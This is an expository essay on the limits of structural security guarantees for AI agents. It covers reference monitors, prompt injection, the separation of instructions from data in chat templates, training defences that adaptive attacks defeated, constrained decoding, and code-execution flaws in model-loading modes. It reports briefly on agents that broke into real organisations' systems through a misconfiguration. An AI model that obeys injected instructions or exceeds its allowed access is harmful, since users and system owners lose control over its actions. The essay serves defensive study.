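# Why structural guarantees in AI systems are often weaker than they appear

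## What a structural guarantee promises and assumes

A structural guarantee is a claim that a system's design prevents some outcome whatever its AI model outputs, provided that stated assumptions hold. Engineers want such guarantees because nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do, and because companies now give these models access to email, files, program code and money. If the design rules out a bad outcome, less depends on how the model behaves. The idea comes from the computer security of the 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal who had to be kept out of other people's files.

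The usual alternative is behavioural assurance, which is confidence, based on a model's training and tests of its behaviour, that it will act well. Take an assistant that sorts a company's invoices. Its developer could train the model not to send money, test it with ten thousand requests meant to elicit a payment, and find that it never attempts one. Or the developer could leave the assistant unconnected to any payment system. Then, even if the model repeatedly outputs an order to transfer 10,000 euros, the assistant has no way to send the money.

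If an assistant passes ten thousand tests without a failure, and the test requests are independent and resemble those it will meet in use, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But an attacker searches for a request that works rather than picking one at random. The missing connection protects the money whatever the request, provided that the system really has no such connection and no indirect route to the money, such as an email to a clerk who pays every request he receives.

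Most serious designs combine fixed rules in ordinary software with defences that rely on a model's judgement. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes fixed rules as predictable and testable but limited in how they account for context. An agent that sends an email straight after reading a document may be sending a summary the user asked for or leaking the contents, and it is hard to write a simple rule that distinguishes the two. A model often can, but defences that rely on its judgement "cannot provide absolute guarantees".

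### How a language model comes to act

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's context window is a single sequence of tokens, limited in length, that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents, and the model's own earlier output.

An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The model can act only by outputting a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies a tool and the details of its use. The surrounding software reads that text and performs the action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Because every effect on the world passes through this software, it can enforce a structural guarantee by blocking actions. When an agent writes and runs its own code, developers usually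 place it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the program inside can reach or change.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For instance, a web page about hotel prices might contain a sentence aimed at any AI agent that visits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attack is possible because a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to keep them apart. The paper concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it.

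### The general form

Written out, a structural guarantee looks like this:

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ for every x in X, P(x)

A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, X is a class of inputs, and P is the property the design guarantees. For the invoice assistant, x is the model's output, and X contains every token string the model could produce, including strings no test has produced. P might be "no payment order reaches the bank from this machine". The assumptions would include that the machine holds no payment credentials, that a firewall blocks access to the bank's servers, that the firewall has no flaw the agent's code could exploit, and that nobody later changes the settings.

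Behavioural assurance supports only a weaker statement, roughly "for nearly every x that resembles the test cases". The stronger "for every x" depends on the assumptions, and their risks add up. Suppose a guarantee rests on ten assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is between 90% and 99%, depending on how much their failures overlap. If even one is false, the implication is still logically valid but no longer shows that P holds, though P may still hold by luck.

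A structural guarantee can fail because one of its assumptions is false. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who types one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days without a break to try them all. That protection assumes the attacker types each guess by hand. If the attacker can instead use a computer that tries a million a second, the assumption is false and the search takes less than half a second.

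Or P may be narrower than people believed. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at file X. If O'Hara is not on the file's access list, the system will refuse the request. But O'Hara may have the right to change the list, or to change who may change the list, and so on upwards. An administrator who checks only the list has shown that O'Hara cannot read the file today, which is a good deal weaker than showing that O'Hara will never be able to read it.

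Harm can also come by a route the guarantee doesn't cover. Disk encryption makes the files on a laptop unreadable to a thief who takes it while it is switched off. But if the same files are also in an unencrypted online backup, a thief who gets into the backup can read them without the laptop. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. They point out that a burglar has to damage the cabinet to get in, so the owner at least learns of the theft. They add that this is rarely true of computers, because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

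The line between a narrow property and an outside route isn't sharp, and with some ingenuity one can redescribe either as the other. But the repairs differ: the O'Hara case needs a stricter rule about the same file, while the backup case needs a wider boundary.

Lastly, the implementation may depart from the design. Suppose a web shop's design requires every page with customer data to check the login first, but a programmer adds a page for printing invoices and forgets the check. Nobody notices, because honest customers log in before they get there. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that such errors survive because normal use doesn't include attempts to gain improper access. Errors that wrongly refuse access come to light sooner because users complain about them.

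Strictly, "the code matches the design" belongs on the list of assumptions as Aₙ₊₁. It deserves separate attention because checking it requires reading and testing the code, whereas one can check a design by argument.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

The classic method for controlling an untrusted program comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which a panel of specialists wrote for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that a malicious user already had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs, whereas earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out. A coding agent that someone has turned against its owner has much the same access and abilities.

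The panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that no program can skip or alter and that checks every attempted action against a policy. The policy is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can rewrite the checker can also change its results. The system must always invoke it, because any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus, and someone has to verify them to the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

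The panel then compared a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, with these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This resembled a reference monitor, but the check did not always happen. To read input or write output, a program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended. The operating system could not itself qualify as the checker, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

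Designs for AI agents have the same requirement. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, sends all access to models, tools and storage through three adapters, and its guarantees hold only if no other path exists. In a working company, an agent may have another path, such as old credentials or direct access to a file system. *AgentKernel* correctly classes this as an operational challenge rather than a theoretical one, but that means a deployment can be unprotected even when the theory is right.

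Attacking a large checker to see whether it survives is no substitute for insisting on a small one. Anderson's panel knew of "tiger teams" that had tried to break into military and commercial systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. But the panel held that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the security of the system would still have been unknown. Adversarial testing of language models has the same limit, which is the main reason to want more than behavioural assurance.

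Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. Díaz and colleagues apply this to agents, arguing that a research agent should not be able to modify financial accounts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions also preserves every earlier prohibition, as long as the enforcement is correct and the meaning of the policy stays fixed. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because a change that fixes one behaviour may disturb another.

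The permissions an agent will need are hard to predict. A phone app does one kind of thing, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. An agent receives its task in loose natural language and may discover halfway through that it needs another tool. A policy strict enough to be safe may then stop the agent from finishing, and loosening it enough to complete the task may permit the harm.

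### What one has to trust, and against whom

A guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not it deserves trust. For an agent, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, has a longer list, which includes the Python interpreter, the storage, and the human operator when approving an action.

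A guarantee can still depend on components left off the list of what must be trusted. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from, keeps most of the software around the model out of its trusted base. It still depends on the parts that intercept tool calls and deliver genuine approvals, as the paper acknowledges.

Some designs place a language model inside the trusted base, for example as a filter that decides which text may reach the agent. *AgentKernel* has two such components, and its designers want to rely on them less. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy correctly. The guarantee then assumes that the filter never errs, and the only support for that assumption is behavioural.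 If P depends on that filter, it is a mistake to call the whole arrangement structural, however solid the rest is.

The threat model is the stated list of who or what may attack a system, with what abilities and access. Anderson put defining the threats before designing against them. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) treats the model as a superhuman adversary but assumes it can neither see nor reach the checker. It does not claim to withstand physical tampering with the trusted base or leaks through side channels, which are incidental effects such as timing. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop hostile text from changing a model's plan, or to stop a trusted recipient from passing data on. Exclusions like these are a sign of careful work, but the guarantee sounds stronger than it is when someone repeats it without them.

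### Proof, code, configuration and prompt

Two systems can have identically worded guarantees with very different support. The strongest support is a proof, a mathematical argument that P follows from the assumptions for a precise model of the system. A proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning from A₁, …, Aₙ to P. It cannot show that the assumptions are true of the deployed system, so Anderson asked for both a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to it before anyone certified a system.

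More often, code enforces the guarantee and nobody has proved anything about the code. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule engine outside the model that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The rule works the same way however persuasive the model's output is. But the property it guarantees is narrow, because six purchases of $90 each would go through without confirmation unless the engine keeps a running total.

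Other guarantees depend on configuration. A firewall or permission system can enforce many policies, good or bad, and a person chooses the settings, which may be wrong even if the code is flawless. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. Its monitor checks actions against a formal policy that is assumed to represent the user's intent faithfully, so the guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Real systems tend to combine all three kinds of support, so a proof about the policy language may still depend on a setting that an administrator entered hastily.

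An instruction in a prompt, such as "Never spend more than $500", provides behavioural assurance rather than a structural guarantee, because it limits spending only if the model complies. This is true even when the model complies very reliably. *AGATE* likewise gives no weight to a model's own statement that an action is safe or approved.

Now suppose that the prompt tells an agent it has no internet access. This sentence is harder to classify because it reads as a description of the structure, not a request. Yet deleting it would not change what the agent can do. If a firewall blocks every outgoing connection, the agent still cannot reach the internet. If the network is open, the agent can reach it with or without the sentence. The sentence therefore adds nothing to a structural guarantee, and any support for its claim comes from how the network is configured.

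The sentence can still affect what the model does with the access it has. It may prevent some futile attempts if it is true, but if it is false it may do more harm than saying nothing, because it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that broke into real organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left open the access that their prompts ruled out. Anthropic later found that the models' recklessness was also at fault, but still held that the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents.

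People in different roles would classify such a fault differently. The person who wrote the prompt would see a false assumption that the system was isolated, while the person who set up the network would see an implementation that departed from the isolated design. Each could reasonably have expected the other to check.

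## Separating instructions from data in a prompt

Chat models and agents usually receive input with labels that distinguish the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page. What happens to these labels between the developer's code and the model's output determines whether it is safe to assume that text marked as web content cannot give the model orders.

### How a chat template marks a role

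A developer's program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The "system" role is for the developer's standing instructions, "user" is for the person's requests, "assistant" is for the model's earlier replies, and "tool" is for outside material such as search results. A chat template is a fixed set of rules for converting this list into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads.

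*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the template for Meta's Llama 3 models. The sequence starts with a beginning-of-text marker. Each message then has a header, which consists of an opening marker, the role name and a closing marker. The header is followed by two line breaks, the content and an end-of-message marker. After the last message, the template ends with a header for the assistant, so that the model continues with its reply.

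A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers, each standing for one entry in the model's vocabulary. The markers are reserved tokens with their own entries, which ordinary writing should never produce. The model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes the embeddings through its layers to compute a probability for each possible next token.

Forged markers are easy to prevent. If a filter removes every reserved token from untrusted text, the sequence contains only the markers that the template put there, whatever the web page contains. This is a structural guarantee in the full sense, and its trusted computing base is little more than the filter, the template and the tokenizer. But people also want the markers to keep the model from obeying instructions inside a tool message. The filter does not prevent this, because an instruction can influence the model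 without any forged marker.

### The comparison with database queries

Databases once had a similar weakness. To look up a customer, a program sends the database a command in SQL, the standard database language. Many early web programs built this command by pasting in whatever the visitor had typed. The name O'Hara could break such a program, because the database read the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as part of the command. Attackers exploited this flaw deliberately, and some could read or change a whole database.

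A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, keeps the command separate from the data. The program first sends the command with an empty slot in it, roughly "find the customer whose name equals ___". The parser, which works out the structure of the command, turns this into a fixed series of operations, one of which compares stored names with the value in the slot. The program supplies the name only after parsing is finished, so the database can do nothing with the name except compare it. The name can change which records come back, but no name can change the operations.

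This guarantee also depends on the database software being correct and on programmers using parameters in every query. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults then made them rare, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem of mixing instructions with data back to payphones. Telephone exchanges received control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the 2600 Hz tone that signaled that a caller had hung up. People used the whistle to make free calls until the telephone system separated the two channels, so that no sound a caller made could pass for a control signal.

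A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has no step that corresponds to the parser's. Write the input as tokens t₁ to tₙ, and the model as a function f whose behaviour depends on its learned parameters θ:

probabilities for the next token = f(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ; θ)

Some tokens in a prompt are role markers and the others are ordinary text, but they all enter the same function, and no component enforces the boundary between instructions and data. Training alone determines how much a marker changes the effect of the words that follow it. Before training, when the model's weights are random, the markers have no meaning. After training, the model usually responds to them as intended, much as it responds to grammar or tone.

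The boundary between instructions and data is also harder to learn than it looks, because the data has to affect the answer. A model can't ignore a web page it fetched to answer a question, and a good summary of an email depends on every sentence, including any requests. The model should report those requests without carrying them out, but natural language has no syntax that distinguishes a request to report from a request to carry out.

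To test what a model learns from such training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples meant to teach it to put system messages above user messages. They then gave it rules about when to refuse a request and inserted a sentence that waived the rules. Only the developer has the authority to waive them, so a model that tracked roles should refuse far more often when the waiver is in the user message. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time with the waiver in the user message and 74% of the time with it in the system message. After fine-tuning, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had apparently taught the model to react to the wording of the waiver wherever it appeared, and had made it less sensitive to roles.

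Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on about 2,300 harmless examples and found that it had learned two shortcuts. It associated certain kinds of task with authority, so swapping the contents of the system and user messages hardly changed its output. It also gave extra weight to text near the start of the prompt. In one test, adding a few bland sentences before the developer's main instruction cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. More training data reduced both shortcuts, but the researchers expected others to appear. They preferred to strengthen the signal that separates system text from user text, by leaving a gap between the two in the tokens' position numbers.

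*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models represent roles internally and found that a text's style affects these representations more than its tag does.

### Measuring separation

To compare models, researchers need a number for how well each one separates instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define one. They describe a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and an extra instruction x, called the probe. The separation score is

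sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much the model's outputs differ when the probe moves from the data to the instructions, and E is the average over many test cases. A model that joins its two inputs and ignores the boundary between them scores 0, because moving the probe doesn't change its outputs.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the paper introduces a benchmark, SEP, with 9,160 test cases. In one, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", would hardly ever turn up in a sentiment analysis, so if it appears, the model has answered the probe. Utility is the share of all cases in which the model gives the answer when the probe is among the instructions. The practical score is the share of those cases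 in which the answer does not appear when the probe is in the data instead.

Nine models of the time, with no special prompting, scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. More capable models often did worse, possibly because they manage to do the task and answer the probe as well. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. A prompt that explained which part was instructions and which was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but the model still answered about 400 questions it had been told to treat as data. The researchers warned that GPT-4 might have had an advantage because they had used it to write much of the benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, and they also ignored some instructions they should have followed.

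SEP is useful for comparing models and for estimating how often they will accidentally follow instructions that appear in data. But its score is an average over harmless probes, so it supports only behavioural assurance.

### Training models to respect the markers

Before 2025, the main attempts to strengthen the separation between instructions and data relied on training. StruQ, from February 2024, combines training with the kind of filter described above. Its front end, which is ordinary software, takes the developer's prompt and the data as separate inputs, joins them with reserved tokens, and deletes any marker that appears in the data. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, because removing one marker can join the two halves of another.

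Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, to follow only the instructions in the prompt. In half of the training examples, wherever an example included data, they added an unrelated instruction to the data and kept the original answer as the correct one. Hand-written attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the models lost little or none of their usefulness. The strongest attack tested, which used an automated search, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%. The researchers described StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

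Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, extended the idea at OpenAI from two kinds of text to several. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. A lower-ranked instruction isn't always illegitimate. If a developer has set up a car-sales bot and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. They therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example:

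- For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request.
- For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

Wallace and colleagues took a simpler approach with web pages, treating every instruction in them as conflicting. Robustness improved by up to 63% across the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of training. The training also made the models refuse some harmless requests, mostly ones that looked like attacks. They added that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

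*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) argued that StruQ's training was one-sided. Given an input with an injected instruction, StruQ raises the probability of the response that follows the developer, but never shows the model a response that follows the injection. SecAlign trains the model on both responses and teaches it to prefer the one that follows the developer. Developers already used this technique, called preference optimisation, to fit models to human preferences. In the SecAlign tests, hand-written attacks never succeeded, and attacks from automated searches mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The paper concluded that the defence generalised well to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

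*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) overturned that conclusion about a year later, in October 2025. It tested twelve published defences, including StruQ and a successor to SecAlign, against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The attacks defeated all twelve, most with success rates above 90%. The 2024 figures are correct for the particular tests they record, but they are poor estimates of what a determined attacker would achieve.

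Training of this kind has continued all the same, and the better models now resist routine attempts well. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked instruction challenged a higher-ranked one, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models upheld the developer's rules against a user 84.6% of the time but resisted instructions in tool results only 69.6% of the time. The lower figure matters more for an agent that reads email and web pages.

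Scores varied widely between models and between kinds of rule. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 100% on the tool results, while the large open model Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. A detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised the average on tool results from 63.4% to 76.2% but barely changed Qwen's score. Models were also much better at refusing to leak information (80.3%) than at keeping their replies in the proper format or language when a tool result called for a different one (49.8%). A wrong format usually does little harm, but it shows that text in the data still influenced the model.

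The method's coverage is also limited. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that no earlier published method penalised violations according to their severity or trained a hierarchy of more than three or four levels. A real deployment may need to rank more sources than that.

### Building the difference into the model

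Wallace and colleagues had suggested special embeddings for messages of different ranks as future work, and the SEP study had also called for changes to the architecture. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) made such a change. In a standard model, a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a web page, and the model has to use context to distinguish the two. ASIDE gives each word two embeddings. An instruction token keeps the usual one. For a data token, the model splits the numbers in the usual embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

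The surrounding program selects which tokens to rotate based on where each piece of text came from, so nothing in a web page can remove the page's label. The rotation adds no parameters, so developers can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune the model to use it.

The researchers did this with six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using ordinary training examples that contained no attacks. SEP scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of standard models given the same training, and utility changed little for most of the models. The average success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The gains were smaller on the four benchmarks where the attacker was the user, and there was no gain on one of them.

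There is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the improvement. A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer of an ASIDE model, but in a standard model it could not do so reliably until several layers later. Giving the injected text ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones made the model obey it almost twice as often. But the results come from single exchanges and standard benchmarks, and earlier defences had also done well on standard benchmarks.

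### Whether any prompt format can give a guarantee

The argument that no prompt format can do so on its own has five steps:

1. A structural guarantee must hold whatever the model outputs.
2. A prompt format changes only what goes into the model. It does not check or block what comes out.
3. Whether an instruction in the data takes effect therefore depends on how the model has learned to respond.
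4. Developers can train and test that response on only a finite number of inputs, and nobody has a proof that covers the rest.
5. So a format alone gives no structural guarantee, and a format together with a particular model gives no proof about every input.

With a flawless template and an untrained model, injected text may have any effect, so the template cannot be the source of the protection. This conclusion depends largely on how a structural guarantee is defined, and someone who trusts templates might object that it has no practical importance, since nobody deploys an untrained model. The more practical question is whether a good template and a well-trained model can together support a claim about every input, and the answer depends on the missing proof.

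David C bases the NCSC's position on how the models work. A database treats commands and data differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". This argument is slightly incomplete, because predicting the next token describes the form of a model's output, and a network could in principle compute a strict rule that disregards every instruction in a tool message. But nobody knows how to train a large model so that it is certain to follow such a rule, or how to check that it does. The statement says both that the risk "may never be totally mitigated" and that it can't be mitigated. The evidence supports the weaker claim, which is enough for someone deciding what to rely on.

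The statement proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the established term for a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model's input may gain the use of all its tools, and to put the main safeguards outside the model, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also concludes. The NCSC still recommends marking data clearly, because this makes attacks harder, but warns buyers against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

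ASIDE builds the separation into the model's architecture by rotating the embeddings of data tokens. This guarantees that every data token is labeled accurately, provided that the program assigns the roles correctly. But the rotation is reversible and loses no information, so the later layers still receive the full content of any injected text and may treat some of it as an instruction. ASIDE has no equivalent of the protection in modern processors, which can mark a region of memory as not executable and then block any code stored there from running.

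A stricter design could connect the network so that data tokens had no influence on which action it chose. The choice would then be the same whatever the data contained, which is a real structural guarantee. This would work for an assistant that always files a summary in the same folder, but not for one told to "accept the invitation if the date is free", because the email has to affect what that assistant does. Once the designer lets the email influence the action, the model again has to judge which influence is legitimate. Wallace and colleagues faced the same trade-off in training, where a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but be much less useful. So the objection succeeds for narrow tasks, though even there the guarantee comes from the network's connections and not from the prompt format.

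Others accept that the boundary between instructions and data is learned, but ask why that matters if it almost never fails. Parameterised queries also depend on software that may have bugs, and engineers routinely accept a small enough failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on 1,824 different scenarios, each run five times.

An attacker can try many times. If an injected instruction works once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends a thousand emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from failed attempts, and a text that works once may work against every copy of the same model. A bug in a database parser is also dangerous, but fixing it restores the guarantee for every input, whereas further training only makes injected instructions less likely to work.

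A high score in one setting may not carry over to another either. McCauley and colleagues found that when the conflicting instruction came from a user rather than a tool result, the same Claude model upheld the developer's rules 93.1% of the time. The rate was only 81.6% when the rules restricted which tools the model could call.

The objection is right when nobody is attacking. Zverev and colleagues describe a simulated email assistant that was told only to summarise. When a coworker asked the recipient to confirm receipt, the assistant tried to send the confirmation. A low measured rate is good evidence that such everyday mistakes will be rare. It may also be enough when each failure does little harm. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. By that standard, a tool that drafts summaries for a person to read can reasonably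 depend on a well-trained model, but an agent that can make payments needs protection that doesn't depend on how the model interprets its prompt.

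## Parsers, safe file formats and constrained output

An ordinary program can check a model's output before anything acts on it, and the check doesn't depend on how the model interpreted its prompt. Such a program usually contains a parser, which determines whether its input fits a given format and what the input means. For example, a British date parser rejects 31/02/2026 and reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April.

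Saying that software has validated an input can mean that the input is well formed, that it is harmless to process, or that its content is true or safe to act on. These claims are easy to confuse. A spreadsheet that opens without an error can still run a hidden program, and one that contains no program can list a supplier's old bank account. A parser can establish that an input is well formed, but whether it is harmless depends on what the software does with each element of the format, and whether its content is true or safe to act on depends on facts outside the file.

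### Forcing output to fit a schema

A schema is a formal description of a format, such as a list of required fields and the values each may take. Developers can force a model's output to fit one by constrained decoding, which restricts the choice of token at every step. Software keeps track of the text so far and works out which tokens may come next. As *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines it, a token is allowed if at least one continuation after it would complete a valid text. The marker that ends the output is allowed only if the text is already valid as it stands. Every other token gets probability zero, and the software scales up the rest so that they sum to 1:

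q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

Here p(v) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. If the schema requires a number next, the model can't output a letter, however high a probability it assigns to one.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every output that reaches the end marker fits the schema, because the marker is available only when the text is valid. This holds even for an untrained model with random weights, so the guarantee is structural, unlike a prompt format. It assumes that the software computes the allowed tokens correctly. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that the guarantee does not cover termination or the meaning of the output. A model that reaches its length limit halfway through a record leaves a fragment, which the next program has to reject.

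Constrained output can be useful for safety. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that while a schema is enforced, the model cannot produce anything outside it, including the tags that mark a tool call. The paper treats this as a drawback, since an agent may need its tools. But a designer who wants a model to read a hostile web page and only fill in a form could rely on this restriction, as long as no later program treats the form's contents as a command.

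### A valid payment to the wrong company

Suppose an assistant reads invoices and outputs payment records. The schema requires a payee from the company's list of approved suppliers, an amount of at most 5,000 euros and an eight-digit invoice number. The payee may also be UNKNOWN, which sends the invoice to a clerk. An invoice for 1,840 euros arrives from Hartmann Metall, a new supplier not yet on the list. The only Hartmann on the list is Hartmann Möbel, an unrelated firm.

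For the first token of the payee, the model gives "Hartmann" a probability of 0.95 and "UNKNOWN" 0.04, and the remaining 0.01 goes to tokens that the schema forbids. After scaling, "Hartmann" has a probability of 96%. Suppose the software picks it. The model now gives "Metall" 0.98 and "Möbel" 0.01. But "Metall" cannot lead to a valid record, so its probability becomes zero, and "Möbel" is the only token left. The finished record is:

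payee: Hartmann Möbel; amount: 1840.00; invoice: 20260417

The output satisfies the schema, but the money goes to the wrong company. The model had read the invoice correctly, but the constraint forced it to output the wrong name. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written "Hartmann Metall", and a check against the supplier list would have stopped the payment.

*Attention Meets Reachability* traces this kind of error to blocking tokens one at a time, which does not choose among the valid outputs in proportion to the model's probabilities for them. In the example, the model's probability for "Hartmann Möbel" is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095, against 0.04 for "UNKNOWN". Choosing between the complete payees in proportion to these probabilities would produce "Hartmann Möbel" 19% of the time. Token-by-token blocking produces it 96% of the time, because the model cannot go back to "UNKNOWN"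 once the conflict appears.

Better decoding would reduce this error, but the model could also misread the invoice, or obey a sentence in it that asks for payment to another approved supplier. No schema can catch either mistake, because the correct and incorrect records have the same form. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the set of valid outputs from a measure of each output's usefulness, and notes that this measure is typically unavailable while the model is running. The software can therefore enforce only validity. The schema may also influence the content. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) observes that a model generates each field's name before its value, so the wording of the name affects what the model writes next.

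The schema still limits the damage, because no valid record can name a payee outside the list or an amount above 5,000 euros. This helps if the list is accurate. To catch a record that names the wrong Hartmann, the company would need to compare it with another source, such as the bank details on a signed contract.

### Two loading modes that still ran code

A well-formed file can still be dangerous if its format can carry a program. For a long time, AI models shared on public sites such as Hugging Face normally came in such formats. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, but many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores objects as instructions for rebuilding them. Loading a pickle file runs those instructions, so a malicious file can take over the computer that opens it, even if the file is well formed.

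PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models, offered a restricted mode for loading model files, called weights_only. This mode accepts only arrays of numbers and a few basic types, and blocks imports that would bring in other code (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. In April 2025, the project's advisory on a publicly recorded flaw, CVE-2025-32434, reported that a file could run code even with the mode on (*PyTorch*, 2025, GitHub Advisory Database). Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which affected all earlier versions.

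Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw. In a later talk, *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) explained that the restricted mode also accepted files in TorchScript, a second PyTorch format that can represent a model as a program. The mode's limits on pickle did not make TorchScript files safe.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had relied on the same guarantee when it fixed an earlier flaw by turning on weights_only. Its advisory, which Corgea reproduces as *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, acknowledges that this did not solve the problem on older versions of PyTorch.

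Keras, another popular library, stores a model's design as JSON, a plain text format for named values. Its loader has a setting called safe_mode, on by default. Keras's advisory on CVE-2025-1550, *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (March 2025) in the GitHub Advisory Database, reported that arbitrary code could run even with safe_mode on, in versions from 3.0.0 until the fix in 3.9.0. The JSON could name Python functions for the loader to import and run, and the loader did not check those names strictly enough. The documentation had promised that safe_mode would block one known danger, a type of layer that can contain arbitrary Python code. It also warned that code might run with the setting off, so many readers would conclude that no code could run with it on.

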